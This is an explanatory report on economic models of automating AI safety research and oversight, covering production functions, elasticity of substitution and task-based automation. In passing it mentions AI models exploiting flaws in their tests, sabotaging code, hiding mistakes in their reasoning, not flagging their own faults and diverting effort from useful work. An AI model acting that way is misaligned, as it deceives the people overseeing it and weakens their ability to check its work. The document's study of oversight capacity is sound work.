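# Economic models of automating AI safety research and oversight

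## Safety research and oversight as economic inputs

AI safety is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend and to limit the harm when they do not. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use AI systems for part of it and expect to use them for much more. Economists have long studied how machines replace human work. They model output as a function of human and machine inputs, and work out how output, costs and pay change as the machines become cheaper or better. The same method can be used to study how much a developer will spend on safety work once AI systems do most of it, and how much of that money will still go to people.

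### What the work consists of

Safety research produces lasting knowledge or methods for making AI systems behave as intended. For example, one researcher might train a model that exploits flaws in its tests, then measure whether it also misbehaves elsewhere. Another might trace which internal computations lead a model to an answer (interpretability), or design the procedure a company uses to test new models before release.

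Oversight is the work of checking what AI systems do, repeated for each new batch of output. An engineer reviews AI-written code before it goes into use. An analyst searches conversations for attempts at misuse, or reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs of a concealed mistake. The same person may do both research and oversight, for example by inventing a test (research) and then running it on this month's model (oversight).

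The best recent figure for the number of people employed in this work comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026 that also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. It estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff between them, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. The labs had declined to supply numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm used a broad definition that included security staff, people who work on harm to users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, but it probably still missed people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low without offering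 their own, and Anthropic objected in particular to the estimate of 119 for its own safety staff.

The count is also out of date. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that late in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others. That would roughly double the base of 119, though the two counts may not define these staff in the same way. Using a narrower definition, Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites estimates that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. Neither this count nor Glass.ai's separates research from oversight, and the two cannot simply be added because Transformer's covers the whole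 field and so overlaps with Glass.ai's.

### Why developers plan to hand it over

The small number of safety researchers is a large part of the reason to automate their work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its user wants), Carlsmith argues that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that they will run out of time if AI systems take over making AI more capable while safety work still depends on people. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in 2023, when its Superalignment team set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The team dissolved within a year, but Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, took the idea to Anthropic. According to Transformer, Leike thinks it is much easier to build a trustworthy model that does alignment research as well as people do than to directly align a system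 far more intelligent than its makers.

AI models already do part of the work of safety research and oversight. Given a description and some supervision, they write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, and developers use them to interpret other models and monitor chains of thought. Checking published results is becoming routine for them too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's findings from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

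Oversight is under pressure because AI agents produce more work than people can read. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had roughly 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time, and that the company devoted between 6 and 12 per cent of its computing resources, depending on the task, to safety monitoring. Human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which calls this an instance of Amdahl's law, because speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Reviewers look for ordinary bugs as well as dangerous behaviour, so the example is only partly about safety, but the same limit applies to any check that a person must make.

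The main dispute is whether AI systems do the work well enough. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earned it a reward, discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work. Carlsmith adds that the difficulty varies with the kind of research. He is optimistic about automating experimental and mathematical research, where results can be checked fairly reliably. Experts have a weaker record of reaching agreement on conceptual work, where they can do little more than think an argument through. He also distinguishes automation from what he calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. An AI system might do all the research while people still evaluate the results and step in when they find a problem.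 Those people have moved from research into oversight, so an economic model that includes only research hours would count their jobs as lost.

### A stock of knowledge and a flow of checks

A finding from safety research can be reused. Suppose a team spends 20,000 hours building a reliable method for detecting sabotage in AI-written code. That number stays the same whether the company applies the method to a million pieces of code or a hundred million. But if a person checks each piece by hand, the hours grow with the amount of code. At six minutes per piece, a million pieces take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year, and a hundred million take 10 million hours, or about 5,000 people working for a year.

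Economists call the first kind of quantity a stock and the second a flow. In symbols, let S be the stock of safety knowledge, R the new knowledge that a year's research produces, and δ the fraction of old knowledge that goes out of date. Then

S next year = (1 − δ) × S this year + R.

For oversight, let Q be the number of AI outputs and v the hours that it takes to check one. Then

hours of oversight = v × Q.

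The term δ matters more in AI safety than in most sciences, because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. OpenAI's Superalignment team gave this reason for its programme, arguing that existing techniques relied on human supervision and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

These equations call for different models. A model of research has to track the stock over time, because this year's R depends partly on earlier findings, and a year of neglect slows all later research. A model of oversight has to compare this week's checking with this week's output. If Q grows tenfold while v and the available hours stay fixed, the audit fraction (the fraction of AI outputs that a person examines) falls to a tenth of its former level, however much the company knows about safety. Research and oversight are still linked, because good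 research lowers v. A better detection method might cut v from six minutes to one, so part of the return on research is the oversight labour it saves.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the main growth models, makes a similar division between automating production and automating research and development. Once machines can readily replace workers in production, growth speeds up sharply and the workers' share of income falls towards zero under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone may speed growth up or leave it bounded, depending on how well many automated researchers can work in parallel. Oversight resembles production, and safety research resembles research and development, so a result about one is poor evidence about the other.

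### The basic terms

A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a person does in an hour. If a person washes 60 plates an hour and a machine washes 240, one hour of the machine supplies four human-equivalent hours. The unit can be used to add human and machine labour together, but each measurement applies only to the task measured. The dishwashing machine supplies no human-equivalent hours of scraping plates or putting them away. Similarly, an AI system may do a day's coding in minutes but be useless at judging whether an experiment was worth running. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are therefore a count of running programs, and converting that count into human-equivalent hours requires knowing what each agent does and how well.

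A production function is a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. For example, a kitchen might run its dishwashing machine for two hours in an evening while people scrape, load and stack. It gets 200 clean plates with one hour of human work, 320 with two hours and 380 with three. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else held fixed. Here the marginal product is 120 plates for the second human hour and 60 for the third. It falls because the machine can wash only so many plates in two hours, however many people help.

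The elasticity of substitution, written σ, describes how readily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If a restaurant's wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of running a machine, and it responds by using about 5 per cent more machine time per human hour, σ is about 0.5. If it uses about 20 per cent more, σ is about 2.

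Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If wages rise and σ is 0.5, the restaurant cuts back on people by less than wages have risen, so its wage bill grows relative to its machine bill. If σ is 2, it cuts back by more, and the wage bill shrinks relative to the machine bill. At exactly 1, the two changes cancel. A fall in the price of machines has the same effect as a rise in wages, which is why σ has so much influence on forecasts about AI. However, σ is defined for small changes from the present mix, so an owner who has halved the kitchen staff still does not know how the restaurant would run with none.

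### Three shares

Discussions of automation often speak of the human share of the work without saying which share they mean. Three quantities need separate names:

- The human cost share is pay to people as a fraction of all spending on safety work.
- The safety cost share is spending on safety work as a fraction of a developer's total spending.
- The human labour share is human hours as a fraction of all human-equivalent hours, human and AI together.

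The "labour share" in growth theory is a share of income, so it corresponds to the human cost share rather than to a count of hours.

A hypothetical example shows how far the three can diverge. A developer spends $1 billion a year in total. It pays $100 for an hour of human safety labour and, at first, the same for a human-equivalent hour from an AI system. The AI price then falls to $1, and the developer doubles its safety budget. The table shows one outcome if people and AI systems are complements and one if they are substitutes.

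| | Before | After, as complements | After, as substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 400,000 | 900,000 | 300,000 |
| AI hours (human-equivalent) | 100,000 | 10 million | 70 million |
| Spending on people | $40 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| Spending on AI labour | $10 million | $10 million | $70 million |
| Human cost share | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Safety cost share | 5% | 10% | 10% |
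| Human labour share | 80% | 8% | 0.4% |

When human and AI labour are complements, the human labour share falls from 80 to 8 per cent, while the human cost share rises from 80 to 90 per cent. AI systems work most of the hours, but those hours have become so cheap that most of the money goes to people. When human and AI labour are substitutes, the human cost share falls steeply even as the safety cost share doubles.

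In the last column, people supply only 0.4 per cent of the hours, yet the developer still employs three quarters of its former human workforce. Near-total replacement, which is often confused with this case, is a much stronger condition. It requires human labour itself to fall to a few per cent of its former level, or less, while output holds or grows. Trammell and Korinek similarly note that horses do a far smaller share of the economy's tasks than they once did, but total spending on them has gone up and down with technology and taste without approaching zero.

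### The models available

Most of the relevant models come from growth theory and describe the whole economy. A recent example, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), adds "artificial labour" to the production function as a separate input alongside human labour and physical capital, with a parameter for how easily it replaces people. Models of automated AI research apply similar equations to the people and computing power used to improve AI, mainly to find out whether progress would be self-reinforcing. Other work looks at single tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that partial automation, with people keeping the least predictable part of the job, is often the cheapest arrangement. However, its calibration covers visual tasks, and it leaves the cost of errors to future work, which is a serious gap for anyone applying it to safety. Models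 of verification come closer to oversight. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the outcome depends on whether experienced people keep checking and steering what machines do, or whether firms automate the checking or abandon it. Very few models deal with safety labour itself. Trammell and Korinek mention it once, citing Korinek's conjecture that people may remain in demand after full automation as the final judges of the values that AI systems should follow. They add that economic theory cannot predict what such services would be worth.

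## Replacing human labour in a two-input production function

The simplest model of automated safety work has two inputs, human safety labour H and AI safety labour M. Economists usually combine them with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

S = [aH^ρ + (1 − a)M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here S is the safety work done in a year, not the stock of knowledge it stood for above. For oversight, it might be the number of outputs checked, and for research, the year's effective research effort. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much human labour counts relative to AI labour. The exponent ρ is determined by σ, the elasticity of substitution. It never exceeds 1, and is negative when people and AI systems are complements, positive when they are substitutes, and zero when σ is 1.

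The outer exponent, 1/ρ, makes output double when both inputs double. That is doubtful for research, because teams working in parallel often duplicate each other's results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models automated AI research and allows for duplication by raising total research effort to a power of at most 1.

Each input is measured relative to its starting level, so H = M = 1 at the start and therefore S = 1. With this scaling, a is the human share of costs at the start if the developer has chosen the cheapest mix of inputs. The examples below use a = 0.5, which means that half the safety budget initially goes to people.

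The same formula can describe different kinds of substitution. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), the two inputs are a worker's skills at two tasks within one job, each with a weight of one half, and σ describes how far strength at one task makes up for weakness at the other. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* instead combines human and artificial labour, but it restricts ρ to values between 0 and 1, and the next calculation shows that this restriction alone makes human labour dispensable.

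### Taking human labour to zero

Suppose a developer cuts H and adds enough M to keep S at 1. Whether H can fall to zero depends on σ.

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the human term aH^ρ vanishes as H goes to zero. That leaves S = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × M, so enough AI labour can do all the work. For example, with σ = 2 and a = 0.5, ρ is 0.5 and S = M/4, so it takes four times the original AI labour to replace all the human labour.

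If σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula as written would require dividing by zero. But as ρ approaches zero, the logarithm of S approaches a weighted average of the logarithms of H and M. The limit is the Cobb–Douglas function:

S = H^a × M^(1 − a).

Without human labour, output is zero however much AI labour the developer buys. The developer can cut human labour (H) to any level above zero and keep output constant, but the AI labour (M) required grows without bound as H approaches zero. With a = 0.5, constant output requires M = 1/H, so a hundredfold cut in human labour requires a hundredfold increase in AI labour.

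If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the AI term (1 − a)M^ρ shrinks as M grows. The human term remains, so output cannot exceed a^(1/ρ) × H, even with unlimited AI labour. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2H, so a developer that wants to keep S at 1 must keep at least half its original human labour. Cutting human labour to 51 per cent of its original level takes 25.5 times the original AI labour, and cutting it to 50.1 per cent takes about 250 times.

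The table shows the AI labour needed to hold output constant, as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Human labour remaining | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.125 | 1.112 | 1.111 | 1.110 | 1.105 |
| 50% | impossible | 2.12 | 2 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| 10% | impossible | 22 | 10 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 1% | impossible | about 20,500 | 100 | 25 | 3.6 |
| None | impossible | impossible | impossible | 2,048 | 4 |

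The production functions in the columns for σ = 0.9 and σ = 1.1 are nearly identical close to today's mix of human and AI labour, but only the second allows AI to replace people entirely. A developer that cuts human labour by a tenth needs 11.2 per cent more AI labour at σ = 0.9 and 11.0 per cent more at σ = 1.1. Nobody can measure AI labour in human-equivalent hours precisely enough to detect that difference. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling on output is 2^9 × H, so 1/512 of the original human labour must always remain. At σ = 1.1, the developer can do without people if it has 2^11, or 2,048, times the original AI labour.

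The results also depend heavily on a, which receives much less attention than σ. For complements, the least human labour that can sustain the original output is a^(σ/(1 − σ)). If people start with 80 per cent of the spending instead of half, this minimum at σ = 0.9 rises from 0.2 per cent of the original human labour to 13 per cent. At σ = 1.1, with the same 80 per cent share, replacing everyone is possible in the model but takes about 49 million times the original AI labour, which no developer could plan on.

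All of these figures are extrapolations, because a CES function assumes that σ is the same at every mix of inputs, which may not be true of real safety work. A developer will probably automate the easiest work first, and the work left to people may then be harder to replace than the early cuts suggested. Better AI systems could make it easier to replace. Even today's value of σ is uncertain for related inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that computing power and cognitive labour are strong substitutes in AI research under one model and almost perfect complements under another.

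### How the budget divides

What a developer can do with its inputs is only half the problem, since it also has to pay for them. Let w be the human wage and r the price of a human-equivalent hour of AI labour. The developer gets the most from its money when the last dollar spent on people adds as much output as the last dollar spent on AI labour. If it did not, moving a dollar from one to the other would increase output at no cost. The ratio of the two marginal products must therefore equal the ratio of the two prices. For the CES function, that condition is

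(a/(1 − a)) × (H/M)^(ρ − 1) = w/r.

Because ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, solving for H/M gives (a/(1 − a))^σ × (w/r)^(−σ). Multiplying both sides by w/r turns the ratio of hours into a ratio of spending:

wH/rM = (a/(1 − a))^σ × (w/r)^(1 − σ).

A fall in r raises w/r, which shifts spending towards people for complements and towards AI systems for substitutes, as in the restaurant example.

Suppose w and r both start at 1 and r then falls a hundredfold. At σ = 0.5 the spending ratio becomes 100^0.5, or 10, so people receive 10 dollars of every 11. At σ = 2 the ratio becomes 1/100. The table gives the human cost share for several values of σ, along with the human hours the developer would buy if it kept its safety output constant and spent less, or kept its safety budget constant and got more output.

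| σ | Human cost share | Human hours, same output | Human hours, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 55% of original | 182% of original |
| 0.9 | 61% | 16% | 123% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 39% | 6% | 77% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.04% | 2% |

The human share of costs is the same in both situations, but employment differs. At σ = 1, for example, half the spending goes to people in both, but the developer either lays off nine tenths of them or keeps them all, depending on its budget.

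The table also shows that elasticities of 0.9 and 1.1 differ less in practice than in the limit. At these prices, neither developer is close to the limit. With output held constant, one keeps 16 per cent of its human labour and the other 6 per cent, because replacing more people with AI labour would cost more than it would save. The opposite results in the limit matter only if AI labour becomes far cheaper still.

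*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves the corresponding result for labour's share of income in a whole economy. The paper also shows that wages can rise while labour's share falls. In its baseline calibration, a 10 per cent increase in the stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35 per cent and output by about 1.38 per cent, so labour's share falls by about 1 per cent.

### Why a fixed Cobb–Douglas function assumes its answer

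Cobb–Douglas is the most convenient of these functions, and the riskiest to use for forecasting shares. When σ is 1, the exponent 1 − σ is zero and prices drop out of the spending ratio:

wH/rM = a/(1 − a).

The human cost share stays at a even if the cost of AI labour falls from the same as human labour to a millionth as much. If someone models safety work with a fixed Cobb–Douglas function and sets a to 0.5 because people now receive half the budget, the predicted human share for 2035 is also half. This prediction only repeats the starting assumption, since no change in the price or quantity of AI labour in the model could alter it.

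Trammell and Korinek encounter the same problem in growth theory. They describe an economy in which machines build more machines, consumption grows exponentially or faster, and labour's share never falls, because the production of consumer goods follows a Cobb–Douglas function. They call this technically possible but set it aside because it depends heavily on σ being exactly 1.

Economists like a fixed exponent partly because the division of income between labour and capital in the United States was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, even though automation continued throughout. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) discusses one explanation, due to Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which people invented new tasks about as fast as machines took over old ones. On that account, the exponent was stable because two large changes offset each other,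 and it could move if either sped up.

### Letting the exponent fall

A better version of the function lets the exponent on human labour fall as AI systems improve:

S = H^α(x) × M^(1 − α(x)).

x is the quality of the AI systems, which might depend on the computing power used to train them, and 1 − α(x) is the share of tasks that they can do, called β in this report. M is the number of human-equivalent AI workers that the developer can run, which is its available computing power divided by the computing power one such worker needs. The formula separates the quantity of AI labour from its quality. Running twice as many copies of the same model raises M without changing the human cost share, while training a model that can take over new tasks raises x and lowers that share.

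The idea goes back to a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which Aghion and colleagues restate. Total output is the product of the outputs of many tasks, each raised to an exponent that reflects the task's importance. People do the tasks that no machine can do, and machines do the rest. Grouping the tasks by who does them gives a Cobb–Douglas function in which the exponent on machines is the sum of the exponents on the automated tasks. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses the same result for two sectors, the market and public services. In each, labour's share of costs is 1 minus the share of tasks automated.

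The change greatly reduces the AI labour needed to replace human labour. With α = 0.5, a hundredfold cut in human labour requires a hundredfold rise in AI labour. If better AI systems bring α down to 0.1, the same cut requires a rise of only 67 per cent, and the human cost share falls from 50 to 10 per cent. A developer that fitted a fixed exponent to today's spending would therefore greatly overestimate how much AI labour it would need.

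Aghion and colleagues leave a multiplying constant out of the derivation, which is harmless while the exponent β is fixed. If all tasks matter equally, however, the constant depends on β. It falls from 2 when half the tasks are automated to about 1.4 when nine tenths are, and to 1 under full automation. If a developer has 100 units of AI labour for each unit of human labour, raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies output by 6.3 without the constant, but by only 4.4 with it.

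*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that can divert effort away from useful work. The exponent on human labour is proportional to the fraction of tasks that people do. When automation lowers that exponent, useful work becomes more rewarding for the agents, so they divert less. Output rises and the probability of a shared loss falls, while wages may rise or fall. These results require people to remain in the tasks that AI cannot perform. If the assignment of tasks changes, the production function has to be derived again. Automation may also lead firms to add AI capacity, which in one case increases diversion and can cancel the improvement.

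Letting the exponent fall removes the circularity, but the human cost share is now 1 − β, so forecasting it requires evidence about how quickly AI systems will take over tasks. The forecast also depends heavily on the order in which they do so. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a calibration in which machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and labour's share falls to about a half. The share reaches zero only after machines take over physical work too, some 80 years later.

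The revised function also keeps σ at 1, which means that the price of AI labour still has no effect on the share once β is given. If tasks are complements, that is wrong. The appendix to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* shows that labour's share then no longer equals the share of tasks left to people. Aghion and colleagues give the ratio for a CES function built from tasks. In this report's notation,

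rM/wH = (β/(1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (M/H)^ρ.

In this example σ = 0.5, so ρ is −1, and at first half the tasks are automated and there are equal amounts of human and AI labour. If β then rises to 0.9 and AI labour per human hour rises a hundredfold, automation multiplies the ratio of AI's share of the money to the human share by 81, and the abundance of AI labour divides it by 100. People then do a tenth of the tasks and receive 55 per cent of the money, compared with 10 per cent in the Cobb–Douglas version.

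In Tadepalli's model, as in that of Aghion and colleagues, the weights in the CES function shift from people to AI systems as β, the share of tasks automated, rises. This shift also raises the ceiling on output. With unlimited AI labour, research effort can reach at most H × (1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for calibration, the ceiling is about 6 times what people could do alone when half the tasks are automated, and about 370 times when nine tenths are. Human labour still limits output at every moment, but progress in AI keeps raising the limit, which would stay constant if the weights were fixed. A developer could therefore hold output constant with fewer and fewer people.

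### Perfect substitution

At the far end of the range, σ is infinite and ρ is 1. The CES function becomes a weighted sum, and with both inputs in human-equivalent hours it is simply

S = H + M.

If human and AI labour are perfect substitutes, the developer uses only the cheaper one. Suppose a developer pays people $100 an hour for checking. If AI labour costs $101 per human-equivalent hour, people do all the work. If the price falls to $99, they do none of it, and the human share of costs drops from 100 per cent to zero. At that price, people keep some of the work only if the developer cannot get enough AI labour, for instance because it is short of computing power.

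Many models of an intelligence explosion (AI progress that accelerates itself through automated research) assume that an AI system can do everything a researcher does, and add the number of copies that the available computing power can run to the human workforce. Tadepalli objects to adding up researchers because it implies that enough weak ones could replace any strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection is at least as strong for oversight. If a flaw in a piece of AI-written code is too subtle for a weak reviewer to understand, a thousand weak reviewers may all miss it.

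Human and AI labour can nevertheless be perfect substitutes in a model where tasks are complements. Tadepalli shows that this happens once β exceeds M/(H + M). With 100 hours of human labour and 9,900 of AI labour, the threshold is 99 per cent. Above it, AI systems can do so many tasks that, if they did them all, each would get less labour than the tasks left to people. People therefore take on some of the automated tasks until every task gets the same input, and total research effort is H + M. An extra human hour and an extra human-equivalent AI hour then add the same amount to research effort.

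In their 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek find that labour's share of income across the whole economy falls towards zero whether machines substitute for workers perfectly or imperfectly. Under perfect substitution, adding machines does not make workers more productive, so wages stagnate or keep growing at their old slow rate. Under imperfect substitution, wages rise rapidly because machines become extremely plentiful and still complement workers slightly.

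If a = 0.5 in the CES function and AI labour grows from 1 to 100 while human labour stays at 1, the effect on the value of an extra human hour depends on how substitutable the two are. Under perfect substitution, an extra human hour still adds 0.5 units of output, while the human share falls from 50 to 1 per cent. At σ = 2, the human share falls to 9 per cent, but an extra human hour adds 2.75 units, five and a half times as much as before. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. Newcomers with exactly the same skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged after investment has caught up, while newcomers with different skills create gains from trade that raise the total paid to existing workers.

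The review gives several limits to this result. If a resource such as land is in fixed supply, more machines and workers have to share it, and wages fall under perfect substitution. Under imperfect substitution, wages rise only if ρ is below the combined income share of capital and labour. If natural resources receive 5 per cent of income, σ must be below 20, which is easy to meet unless people and machines are almost interchangeable. Wages can also fall if better robots draw capital away from the equipment that makes workers productive. A developer would face the same trade-off if it took computing power from its human researchers' experiments to run more AI researchers.

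Trammell and Korinek are cautious about how high wages would end up. They discuss a calibration by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise during automation, then fall and stagnate at a low level once machines and people are perfect substitutes. But economists cannot directly observe the productivity terms in the production function, so two versions of the function can fit all the data from before full automation equally well and still imply different wages after it.

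The review's findings describe how wages change when the supply of labour is fixed. A single developer hires safety workers from a wider market, so it mostly takes wages as given and chooses how many hours to buy. If human hours become more productive, the developer may hire more, but only if it wants much more safety work. At σ = 2, after a hundredfold fall in the price of AI labour, a developer with an unchanged budget buys 2 per cent of the human hours it bought before. It would have to increase its safety budget about fiftyfold to buy the original number of human hours at the same wage.

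## Models that automate safety work task by task

An AI system tends to take over some parts of a job completely and leave other parts alone. Task-based models represent this directly, whereas a two-input function treats safety work as one activity in which AI systems gradually displace people. In a task-based model, output combines many tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. The approach goes back to Zeira's 1998 model, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it further. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) follows the same basic rule that people can do every task and machines can do only the automated ones. These models describe whole economies, so applying them to safety work requires an invented example.

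### A safety project as a list of tasks

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new coding model plants sabotage in the programs it writes. The project has ten tasks:

1. Choose the question.
2. Read earlier work.
3. Design the experiment.
4. Write the programming problems.
5. Build the software that runs the test.
6. Run the model on the problems.
7. Label its programs as sound or sabotaged.
8. Analyse the labels.
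9. Write the report.
10. Judge whether the result is real or an accident of the test's design.

The team has 1,000 hours and spends 100 on each task. To keep the units simple, let y be ten times the hours that go into a task, so that y is 1,000 for every task here. The project's output is then

S = [(y₁^ρ + y₂^ρ + … + y₁₀^ρ)/10]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If people do everything and divide their time evenly, S equals H, the total human hours.

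This is the CES function again, but σ now describes how far more of one task makes up for less of another, such as whether extra labelling can compensate for hasty judgement. Within an automated task, human and AI labour are perfect substitutes, since an hour of labelling is worth the same whoever supplies it. In most task-based models of AI, σ is below 1, which makes every task a weak link, meaning that more of the other tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage of it.

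### The ceiling on output

AI systems now take over tasks 1 to 9, and people keep only the final judgement. The automated task share, β, is 0.9. People move all their hours to the tasks that remain, so y rises from H to H/(1 − β) for each of those. AI labour M spreads over the automated tasks and gives each of them M/β. Substituting both into the formula gives

S = [β(M/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(H/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

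As in the two-input function, when σ is below 1 the AI term shrinks to nothing as M grows, which leaves only the human term:

S = (1 − β)^(1/ρ) × H/(1 − β) = H(1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Tadepalli's model of AI research also has this ceiling, which the table gives as a multiple of H. The row at 99 per cent represents a project split into a hundred smaller tasks, with one left to people.

| Tasks automated | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
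|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

With σ close to 0, every project still needs its full 100 hours of judgement. The team used to spread 1,000 hours over ten tasks and can now spend them all on judgement, so it completes ten projects instead of one. At σ = 0.5, a large increase in experiments and analysis also makes each hour of judgement more productive, so the team can complete the equivalent of 100 projects with 10 hours of judgement each.

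The last few tasks account for nearly all the gain. At σ = 0.5, automating one task out of ten raises the ceiling from H to 1.2H, and automating five raises it to 4H. Automating a ninth task raises it from 25H to 100H. A developer that automated half its safety tasks and saw a modest improvement would therefore have little reason to expect only a modest improvement from the other half.

The ceiling also implies a minimum amount of human labour needed to keep output at its old level. With 90 per cent of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, that minimum is 10 per cent of the original hours when σ is close to 0, about 4 per cent at σ = 0.3 and 1 per cent at σ = 0.5. In this model, a developer that only wants as much safety work as before can therefore replace nearly all human labour without automating every task. If it wants a hundred times as much, it needs all of the original human hours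 at σ = 0.5.

These results assume that people can move to the remaining tasks. If they cannot, the factor 1/(1 − β) drops out and the ceiling falls to H(1 − β)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). At 90 per cent automation, that is 10H instead of 100H when σ = 0.5, and there is almost no gain when σ is close to 0. A safety team probably falls between full reallocation and none. Someone who built test software may learn to judge experimental designs, but a contractor who labelled programs may not.

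### From time saved to output gained

AI systems often speed a task up without taking it over. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft by an economist at METR (an organisation that measures what AI systems can do), gives a formula for that case. Suppose a person spends a share s of their time on certain tasks, and AI makes them k times as fast at those tasks. If they then divide their time in the best way, output rises by the factor

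((1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1)).

As k grows without limit and σ stays below 1, this approaches (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)), the same ceiling as before with s in place of β. The formula therefore covers the range from today's tools to full automation of a given set of tasks. If AI made a safety team ten times as fast at eight of its ten tasks, output would rise 4.9-fold at σ = 0.5, well below the ceiling of 25.

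The gain depends on σ and on when somebody measures s. Cunningham tabulates both for a fivefold speed-up on tasks that take 10 per cent of working time:

| σ | Output gain if the 10% was measured before AI | Output gain if the 10% was measured after |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

The columns differ because people change how they spend their time. When tasks are complements, a faster task takes up less of the day. If σ is close to 0, a task that takes 10 per cent of the day after the speedup must have taken about 36 per cent before, and speeding up 36 per cent of the day is worth far more than speeding up 10 per cent. A developer that surveys its safety staff only after they have adopted AI tools could misjudge the tools' effect by a factor of four or more.

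Cunningham applies the method to a study in which Anthropic estimated time savings from conversations with its model Claude. As he understands it, people used Claude for about a quarter of their tasks and finished those tasks in a fifth of the time. With these figures, the formula gives an output gain of 25 per cent for perfect complements and about 50 per cent at σ = 1. He warns against relying on a constant elasticity for changes this large, and would prefer to trace how the time people spend on a task varies with how fast they can do it.

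He guesses that language models are mostly substitutes for his other work. They let him do 16 hours' worth of work in an 8-hour day, but much of it is fact-checking, literature reviews and charts that he would otherwise have skipped, so his real gain is much less than double. Similarly, if a safety team runs hundreds of extra experiments because they have become easier to run, the hours those experiments would have taken by hand are a poor measure of how much the team has learned.

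### The last task

Human hours limit output as long as people do even one essential task, so the table of ceilings still shows a limit at 99 per cent. At 100 per cent, AI systems can do everything, and output is H + M, which grows with every AI hour the developer buys. The size of this difference depends on the quantity of AI labour. The next table shows output per human hour at σ = 0.5.

| AI hours per human hour | 90% of tasks automated | 99% automated | 100% automated |
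|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 101 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 5,050 | 10,001 |
| 1 million | 100 | 9,903 | 1,000,001 |

A developer with 100 AI hours for each human hour gains almost nothing from automating the last hundredth of the work, because it runs short of AI labour before it runs short of people, whereas a developer with a million AI hours per human hour gains a hundredfold. The difference between nearly full and full automation will therefore matter little while computing power is scarce and a great deal once it is plentiful.

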